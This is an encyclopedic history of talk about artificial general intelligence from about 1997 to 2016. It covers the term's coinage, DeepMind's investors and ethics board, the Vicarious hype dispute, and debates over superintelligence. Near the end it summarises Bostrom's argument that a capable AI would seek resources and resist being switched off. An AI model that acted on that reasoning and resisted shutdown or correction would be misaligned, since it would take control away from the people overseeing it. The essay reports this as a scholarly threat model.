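# Talk of artificial general intelligence before ChatGPT: its influence on early AI policy and its reception in industry

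## What "AGI" meant before language models, and who used the word

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Between about 2000 and November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a few researchers, companies and donors argued that such a system was possible and that the world should plan for it. Most AI researchers largely ignored them. But some of AGI's proponents later founded leading laboratories, and late in this period governments wrote their first national AI strategies. People still disagree about how much talk of AGI shaped those strategies, and about whether the proponents believed what they said or used it to win money, staff and influence.

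### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Nearly all the AI built or sold in those years was narrow AI, designed for one task or a few related ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. An AGI would be able to learn to play chess, draft a contract and plan a factory, as a person might. Government documents of the period often call AGI "General AI". A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field.

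Many of the people who took AGI seriously expected superintelligence to follow soon after it. Their reasoning was roughly that a program equal to a human engineer would not tire, and that its owners could make any number of copies without schooling each one for twenty years. Some of those copies could work on AI itself. If they produced a better system, that system could do the same work faster, and the gains might compound into what writers called an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made the idea famous as the "technological singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that by 1993 Vinge had added a social mechanism to the technical ones, arguing that the advantage of getting there first would be so large that nobody would hold back. A person can doubt any step of this argument and still think AGI worth planning for, because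 a machine that did most office work would matter a good deal even if it never improved itself.

The meaning of AGI also changed over time. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions stopped including physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Two people who both forecast AGI "in twenty years" might therefore have meant quite different machines.

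### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud, who worked in the physics department of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny self-copying machines. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such AI need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it can do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

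Gubrud's worry followed from that definition. He argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because even highly motivated workers get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars. Without them in arms factories and command posts, a state could expand its forces about as fast as its machines and materials allowed. A rival of similar strength would then be afraid to start its own buildup late, and might see reason to strike first. He wanted arms control with intrusive inspection and, in the long run, a single international security system.

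The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" therefore came in an argument addressed to governments. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who later spread the term, lived nearby in Maryland but heard of the paper only years after he began using the term himself.

Goertzel's own account, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), begins around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He knew the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using. Goertzel rejected it because its opposite, "weak AI", would insult the people who had built existing systems, and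 because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines can have minds. "General intelligence" also recalled a respectable idea in psychology, the "g factor", which is the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the term. In a later interview (AI Podcast Clips, *Origin of the term AGI*), Goertzel said the suggestion came from either Legg or Peter Voss, an entrepreneur on the same email list. Voss told a podcast made by the chip company Intel that the three of them had settled on the phrase together. TIME magazine's 2023 profile of Legg credits him and treats his coinage as independent of Gubrud's. Goertzel has dated the book *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) to 2005, but the publisher's record lists a hardcover published on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright.

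Mitchell sees the new name as an attempt to return to AI's original goal, by people who felt that their colleagues had become too absorbed in chess and other single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". In her view it split the field into those doing the meaningful work and everyone else, although the supposedly limited work on games later helped to advance machine intelligence. The book gives her some support, because Goertzel and Pennachin use it to set AGI work apart from "run-of-the-mill" AI research.

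### A subject on the fringe

Early AI researchers aimed to build general intelligence, and the field's leaders made promises they could not keep. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. When that failed to happen, funders cut back and asked for applications. By the 1990s many researchers avoided the phrase "human-level" because it made them sound like dreamers, and the field regained credibility through speech recognition and other problems on which it could measure progress.

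That history still affected how people received talk of general AI in the 2000s. Legg told the journalist Cade Metz, for Metz's book *Genius Makers*, that in about 2007 a person who brought up the subject was "at best eccentric". Gil Press repeats the remark in his short history, *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024). Legg also told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, had thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecasts before they changed their minds in 2023.

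Writing from the time supports these memories of early ridicule, though they come from a man who later succeeded, and such stories flatter the person telling them. Goertzel and Wang (2007), in *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, a volume that grew out of a 2006 workshop, felt the need to insist that the topic was "far from a frivolous one". Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself part of the AGI community, called AGI a "tiny little subfield" in his 2008 essay *Above-Average AI Scientists*. Goertzel's retreat from "Real AI" also fits these memories.

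### The people who took it seriously

The research community was small, and Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 volume included much of it. Among the contributors were Voss, Yudkowsky, the Swiss-based computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate. From 2008 the group held a yearly conference. Its members used different methods. Some wanted to simulate brains or write an architecture by hand, while Hutter took a mathematical approach. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable world that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so it served as a definition of general intelligence rather than a design for a working system.

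Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first aimed to hasten superintelligence, but then concluded that a system built without great care over its goals would probably be disastrous, and the institute turned to working out how to prevent that. It raised its money from private donors and stood mostly outside academia. Its circle overlapped with Legg's, and in the 2000s it gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work on "machine super intelligence".

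The subject gained respectability at Oxford University, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study threats to the survival of the species, including AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* later brought the subject to a much wider public. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the institute, wrote that true AI would completely transform human society and might be extremely dangerous, so it was important to know whether predictions about it were any good. He used "AI" for a machine with human-comparable abilities, though he noted that "AGI" would be a less ambiguous modern term. He and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found that forecasters tended strongly to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, which is a reason to be wary of treating such dates as evidence.

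The first companies that set out to build AGI were small. Goertzel ran Webmind in New York in the late 1990s, where Legg and Pei Wang worked for him, and he and Pennachin later designed a system called the Novamente AI Engine. Voss started a firm in California with AGI as its eventual product. None of them came close to building it. DeepMind, which Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, was the first to pursue the goal with substantial funding.

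Some of that money came from technology entrepreneurs who already held views about the long-term future. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, both gave to Yudkowsky's institute. A commenter in the online discussion *Google may be trying to take over the world* called Tallinn a top donor to MIRI and said he was also connected with DeepMind. One person could thus fund warnings about AGI while having ties to a company trying to build it, and supporters and critics have interpreted that dual role in opposite ways ever since.

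Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find by evidence and argument where money and work do the most good, arrived later and brought larger sums. It grew out of groups such as GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund analysts set up in 2007 to compare charities, and Giving What We Can, which Oxford philosophers launched in 2009 to persuade people to pledge a tenth of their income. The name dates from 2011. At first its followers mostly compared charities that fight poverty and disease. Part of the movement then argued that people who are not yet born matter too. On that view, human extinction would destroy an enormous amount of future good, so even a small cut in its probability could be worth more than many certain benefits today. Few people worked on AI risk, which suggested that extra money or researchers might make a large difference. Critics answer that this reasoning can justify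 almost anything, because nobody knows the probability or can measure the value of the future. The largest funder associated with the movement was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, mainly finance.

The word "AGI" came from Maryland and from an email list with members on several continents, years before effective altruism had a name. *agi (disambiguation)*, in the newsletter jasmi.news, traces the entire way people now talk about AI, including in policy conversations, to about fifty transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists, mostly around San Francisco. That location is wrong for the word itself, and the larger claim about policy needs evidence from the policies.

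### Telling whether people meant it

Talk is sincere if the speaker believes it, and strategic if the speaker chooses it for its effect on an audience. A speaker's beliefs can't be observed directly, but the record provides some evidence of them.

One way to judge whether a speaker meant what he said about AGI is to compare it with what he said in private. If a founder warns of AGI in public but treats it as a joke in emails to colleagues, the warning was probably for show. Agreement between the two is evidence of sincerity, though weaker if the speaker hoped to recruit the private reader or raise money from him. Another check is whether the speaker risked anything by talking about AGI, which depends on the date. In 2002 an AI researcher who did so risked his reputation, but fifteen years later the same talk could get him a paid job. It also helps to see whether the claim changed with the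 listener. A change of emphasis is ordinary tact, but telling investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is remote is a stronger reason for doubt.

Legg does well on these checks. He told TIME that more than two decades earlier, while he was a software engineer, he read a book by Kurzweil and put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. Legg's own account is the only evidence for that early estimate, but he gave the same figure to the online forum LessWrong in 2011 and had not changed it in 2023. He also acted on it by going back to university for a doctorate in 2003, when the subject offered poor career prospects.

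When Legg interviewed applicants at DeepMind, he would bring up how soon AGI might come and what it might do to see how they reacted, since many people found the idea "completely bonkers". He believed what he was saying and also used it to sort candidates. Goertzel, too, believed in his subject, but when he chose its name he considered who might take offence.

Much of the argument about motives overlooks people who sincerely believe what they say about AI and also have an interest in saying it. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, divides people who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", which leaves out anyone who is both sincere and self-interested. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan", and it may be one even if the people who use it believe in it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member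 of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it in earnest. Her testimony carries some weight because she had seen one such company from the inside.

Someone who believes that AGI is coming, and that it matters who builds it, has reason to seek money, staff and friends in government. So does someone who is bluffing. Evidence that a speaker sought those things therefore does little to show whether he was sincere, and a contradiction between what he told different people does much more. The consequences of what people said don't show whether they meant it either. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the people loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.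 Even if that is right, those people may have been sincere.

### Telling whether it changed anything

Influence on government has to be studied separately from sincerity, since officials can ignore a sincere warning and act on an insincere one. The inquiry can start with policy traces, meaning definitions, recommendations, budget lines, offices or legal duties in government documents that can be tied to concern about AGI. A budget line or legal duty is stronger evidence than a sentence in a strategy, which commits the government to nothing. Some mentions are evidence against influence, as when officials raise AGI only to explain why they will not plan for it. Definitions deserve more attention than they usually get because, as Mitchell told Scientific American, the way a policy defines AGI could change how it applies.

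It is harder to tell whether the policy would probably have been the same without the talk of AGI. Governments had many other reasons to act on AI, including jobs, weapons, privacy, discrimination and rivalry with one another. If a ministry had already planned to fund AI research for economic growth, a paragraph on AGI in the final text shows little more than that officials listened to someone who raised the subject. Earlier drafts, the recollections of the officials involved, or a comparison with a government that heard little about AGI and did the same thing can help, but the answer is usually a matter of probability. Influence can also leave no written record, for instance when a fellowship places a sympathetic adviser in a minister's office, so the lack of a record makes influence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

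## DeepMind seeks investors and a buyer, 2010–2014

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman looked for money in 2010, they had no product to show investors, only the aim of building AGI. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. He had known Suleyman since childhood. McDowell (2026) reports a conversation at Stanford in which Hassabis recalled telling a few venture capitalists that step one was to "solve intelligence" and step two was to use it to solve everything else. People were "quite confused," he said, "but we really meant it."

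Hassabis was recalling this sixteen years later, after winning a Nobel Prize, but he had said much the same in public in August 2010. His talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", was at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine, Hassabis argued that researchers had tried two routes to AGI and that neither would work. Some had tried to write by hand all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he thought the mind was too subtle for that. Others were copying the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to trying to understand Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed instead to study the brain's methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep and drawing general principles from them, and to write software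 that worked the same way.

### Three investors and their reasons

Hodson says the lecture was a pretext, and that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. In his 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby gives Legg more of the credit. According to a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey (2025) also writes, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, that Yudkowsky helped make the connection. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis then got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, particularly the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. The New York Times reported that story in 2023, and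 Business Insider relayed it in *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel put in £1.4 million. He had explained his interest in such bets well before he met Hassabis. At the 2007 Summit, as Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) recounts, he argued that the only real choice was to bet on the singularity succeeding wildly. An investor who correctly bets on the end of humanity cannot collect. Two years later he told the same conference that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Mallaby adds another motive, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he declined to invest more because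 it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre thing to think in 2012, and the price may have been reason enough. Still, if Mallaby is right, the low standing of AGI among scientists was part of its appeal to DeepMind's first big investor.

Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind because the technology frightened him. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said of his strategy in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, ended up with about 1 per cent of the company and sat on its board. He gave this explanation long after investing, but evidence from before DeepMind existed supports it. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us* describes how he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, spent most of a year reading them, and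 then emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity".

Tallinn also adjusted his emphasis to suit his audience, though his underlying belief stayed the same. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he co-founded in 2012, studies climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. He told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs" that might lead people to worry about superintelligence. By 2023 he thought the investment strategy had failed. He complained to Semafor of "a dissonance" in the AI companies between private concern and public reluctance to act on it, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were only for show.

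In June 2014, Elon Musk said on American television that he had invested in DeepMind and a second AI company, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on" and not to earn a return (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). He also said he worried about a catastrophe like the one in the *Terminator* films. DeepMind's investors had already collected their profit by then, so he had nothing to lose by disclaiming interest in it. A fuller story appeared only in 2023, again in the New York Times. As Benzinga's *Elon Musk called AI an existential risk for human civilization* retells it, Hassabis told Musk in 2012 that his plan to settle Mars would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there, which left Musk speechless, and he invested soon afterwards. If the story is accurate, Hassabis had pitched the danger of AGI to a man who feared for humanity's survival, having pitched its promise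 to others. This was good salesmanship, but it was also consistent, since the founders believed AGI could be both enormously useful and dangerous.

Legg said so publicly in a 2011 interview, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human-level AI was to wipe out humanity within about a year of being developed, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate. He doubted that anyone could prove such a system safe before knowing how it would work, and he feared an arms race if large companies or governments began to "secretly panic". Like the Summit audience, the interview's readers already took AGI seriously. But Legg also raised the subject with people who might have been put off by it, including job applicants. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him had made her worry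 about her children's future. The company was more guarded with the general public. Hodson found in 2019 that researchers needed layers of internal approval before submitting a paper, and that DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare people with the prospect of AGI.

### Facebook, Google and the terms of sale

By the end of 2013 DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and employed about 50 people, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*, a news report from January 2014. Accounts differ on whether it needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, the company faced uncomfortable limits on its funding, and Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. Hodson relied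 on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused to speak to him. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. His book is therefore the better guide to how Hassabis now explains the sale, though not necessarily to DeepMind's finances in 2013. Thiel's refusal to invest again does suggest that money was getting harder to find.

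Facebook held advanced talks to buy DeepMind, but they collapsed late in 2013. Google announced its purchase in January 2014. Neither Google nor DeepMind disclosed the price, and press figures ranged from $400 million, in Re/code, to more than $500 million, in The Information. Hodson later put it at $600 million. He also says that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent, which on Thiel's £1.4 million would come to about £70 million. Business Insider reported that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg praised Hassabis for using Facebook's interest to get a better deal from Google.

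A company could want DeepMind without believing in AGI. Two months after the sale, Ben Goertzel's *Lessons from Deep Mind Vicarious* (2014) pointed out that machine learning was already valuable to Google's search and advertising businesses and that face recognition would be valuable to Facebook. Both companies were also competing for a small number of specialists. Google's co-founder Larry Page, however, had a longer-standing interest in AI. His father studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Hodson calls him a sympathiser of DeepMind at the highest level. The evidence suggests that both commercial interests and Page's enthusiasm motivated Google, but it doesn't show which had more effect on the price.

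In return for the sale, DeepMind asked Google for something unusual, a board to oversee the use of the technology. Efrati (2014), *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on the day the news broke that Google had agreed. "What, exactly, does that mean? No idea," wrote Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. People who shared Legg's worries were not much more confident. *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, a LessWrong post, described asking Legg about the board and learning that the company was not talking to the media. The discussion there included doubts that anyone could enforce such a promise against "Google's army of lawyers".

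Hodson reported five years later, citing a person familiar with the deal, that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale and that senior London barristers had drafted it. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", and stopped Google from taking over the company's intellectual property on its own authority. According to another source, all three founders sat on the board. The agreement is among the better evidence that the founders meant what they said about AGI. Few investors or customers were asking for such an agreement in 2013, the founders got little publicity from it because they kept its details secret, and a buyer might well have paid more for the company without it.

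### What became of the promises

DeepMind never publicly named the board's members. The Guardian asked repeatedly after the sale and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that this was "progressing very well", and that it was "an internal board". The company would not say publicly whether the board had ever officially met.

The first serious test of DeepMind's independence concerned medical records. In February 2016 Suleyman launched DeepMind Health to build Streams, an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient got worse. He appointed an Independent Review Panel of outsiders and wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". According to people Hodson interviewed, panel member Mike Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing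 than oversight. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and within days DeepMind announced that its health team would join it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contracts had yet moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

Meanwhile the founders also sought more independence by negotiating with Google for years over a separate legal structure for their research. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*, lists a partial spin-out and a structure used by non-profit groups among the options. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An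 ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it had lost £282 million in 2017 and depended on Google for computing power. Its main leverage was the loyalty of its researchers and the good publicity they brought.

Google tightened its control of DeepMind after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to keep from falling behind (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In May 2026 DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise over military contracts, according to Fortune. The essay *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (July 2026) describes how the researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop an agreement that let the US Department of War use Google's models for almost any purpose, including autonomous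 weapons. It calls the episode "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing of the kind would happen. In August Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Google described this as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Engineers quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) saw a further loss of independence, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

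In a 2025 column carried by the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson argues that the altruistic aims of DeepMind and OpenAI gave way to the race to win the generative AI market. The wording of the 2014 contract may also have mattered. If it covered only core AGI technology, as Hodson's source said, Google could absorb the health team, merge the laboratories and sign military contracts without triggering it, as long as nobody declared that AGI had arrived. The safety talk was probably sincere and did produce a legal document, but no public account describes Google making a decision because of it.

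### Vicarious and the charge of hype

Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up, was raising money in the same years with a similar promise. Its co-founder Scott Phoenix said, in press reports collected under the title *Worries Musk*, that the ultimate aim was "a computer that thinks like a person", except that it would not have to eat or sleep. In 2012 Vicarious raised $15 million in a round led by Good Ventures, the investment firm of Dustin Moskovitz, who would later finance much of the work on AI risk. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that Vicarious had registered as a flexible-purpose corporation, a Californian company form that may put social benefit ahead of profit, and that it did not expect to show full AI before 2028.

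In October 2013 Vicarious (2013) announced that its software had passed a "first Turing test". The software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs, with success rates of up to 90 per cent; a CAPTCHA counts as broken at 1 per cent. Yann LeCun, a leading deep learning researcher then at New York University, called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind" in a post preserved in the mailing-list thread *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013). He argued that only spammers cared about reading CAPTCHAs, that recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and that a company could easily claim success on data it had put together itself, since no rival could beat it there. He advised journalists to ignore vague claims from start-ups that had no results on widely accepted benchmarks, and to be even more suspicious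 of any company that said its software worked on the principles of the human brain.

LeCun was also defending his field. He wrote that wild claims, often made to impress investors or funding agencies, had "killed" AI four times in five decades, and that neural networks had suffered twice. Dileep George, the other founder of Vicarious, answered that he had tested the system on 10,000 CAPTCHAs from Google's own service, which anyone could download, and that results on standard benchmarks would follow. He asked whether LeCun had reacted the same way to Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. George's reply addressed the suspicion that the test was rigged, but not the objection that reading CAPTCHAs is little evidence of thinking like a person.

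Vicarious continued to attract investors after the rebuke. LeCun joined Facebook that December to run its AI laboratory, and within months his new employer, Zuckerberg, and the actor Ashton Kutcher had joined a $40 million funding round for Vicarious (Clifford, *The Robots Are Coming*). In May 2014, in an online question-and-answer session excerpted in the quotation collection *Yann LeCun*, LeCun again warned readers not to "get fooled by people who claim to have a solution to Artificial General Intelligence". By July 2017 Vicarious had raised $122 million, and SiliconANGLE (2017) listed Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among its earlier backers.

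These investors knew they would have to wait. *The ghost in the machine*, a profile of Vicarious, said that the company's first full product might not appear until 2031. This suggests that Vicarious did not trick its backers with promises of quick success, although such a distant date also spared it from having to show results. DeepMind, which had emphasised neuroscience just as much in its pitch, had evidence of the kind LeCun demanded. In December 2013 it published a paper on a program that learned to play several Atari video games from screen images, and other researchers could try to beat its scores. The program still fell well short of general intelligence. Hodson notes that moving the bat in the game Breakout very slightly would have made it fail until it had trained thousands more times.

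Vicarious later published in *Science* and said it had raised a total of more than $250 million. It turned to robots for warehouses and factories but kept AGI on its published roadmap. Like DeepMind, it came to be owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

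## Researchers and companies argue over superintelligence, 2014–2016

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 made journalists curious about how far AI might go, and Nick Bostrom gave an alarming answer later that year in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine's ability and goals are separate, so it could be extremely capable and still pursue an aim that nobody would endorse. Whatever its aim, it would usually have a better chance of achieving it with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. The people who set the aim might therefore never get the chance to correct a mistake in it. According to BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, the book became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

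Musk did the most to spread the idea. On 2 August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He later said that by building AI "we are summoning the demon". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, thought this alarmist and invited him to dinner in Palo Alto on 19 November. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives joined them and tried to change Musk's mind. Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory, recalled Musk telling them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

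The dinner is evidence that both sides were sincere. According to a witness who disagreed with him, Musk said the same thing there as in public, and the Facebook group made the argument that Zuckerberg would later make publicly. A few weeks afterwards, Musk phoned LeCun for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The request was consistent with his warnings, which were about machines smarter than people and not about narrow AI such as self-driving cars.

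Many machine-learning researchers found the warnings absurd. One of them, Neil Lawrence, wrote in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) that his colleagues were taking "faltering steps" towards recognising speech and objects, and that it seemed ridiculous to connect this with a demon. At the closing banquet of their main annual conference in December 2014, he and a few others discussed how the publicity might affect their research. They disagreed about priorities, but all thought they should join the debate or someone else would speak for them.

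### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

People who worried about superintelligence wanted to talk to those researchers too. The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to organise it and Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH. To let people speak candidly, the organisers kept the media out and shared nobody's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They announced the event only after it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post. Musk and all three founders of DeepMind attended.

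The public result was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories said that AI was making steady progress and could bring huge benefits, perhaps an end to disease and poverty. They recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document gave examples of such research in fields including economics, law, philosophy and computer security. The signatories did not ask for a law, a pause or a regulator, and the letter does not contain the words "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction".

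This mild wording attracted a wide range of people. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its magazine. The founders of DeepMind and Vicarious signed, as did Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. So did LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who later became two of the best-known critics of talk about superintelligence. A signature therefore shows support for making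 AI reliable, but gives very little indication of whether the signatory expected AGI.

On 15 January, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). "I agree with them." According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to subjects such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

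The institute chose 37 projects. One was a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, and $1.5 million went to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that its share would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the largest research institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Open Philanthropy also contributed money, and explained in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* that it judged it plausible that AI would match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century". Within six months, a letter that never mentioned superintelligence had helped to bring in money for research on it, although much of the programme concerned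 more ordinary problems.

### The Montreal symposium

By the end of 2015, critics were making three objections to the talk of AGI. Some thought AGI was too far off to be worth planning for, some thought the concept was too unclear to discuss, and others thought the talk itself harmed AI research. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Leading industrial researchers argued over them in public on 10 December, at a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society at that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) in Montreal. Lawrence and his friends had talked at the previous year's conference.

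Two detailed accounts of the symposium survive, both from the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in showing that the field was coming round to its view. Ariel Conn wrote one for the institute's website, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute who had helped to organise the symposium, wrote the other. But both report the sceptics' arguments at length, and they agree on what the main speakers said.

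In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) reports that LeCun preferred not to discuss human-level intelligence "because I don't know what that means really". He argued that human intelligence is less general than people like to believe and that AI would not resemble it. He said that instincts make people do bad things to one another, but he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine.

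He had a point about the term "AGI", which people used for quite different machines. But the case for concern does not depend on a machine resembling a person. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), which shared the concern, had already explained that the fear was of a machine that might destroy humanity as a side effect of doing something else, not one that would "wake up" and turn on humanity. Bostrom argued that a machine would have a reason to protect itself even without an instinct to do so, since being switched off would prevent it from finishing almost any task.

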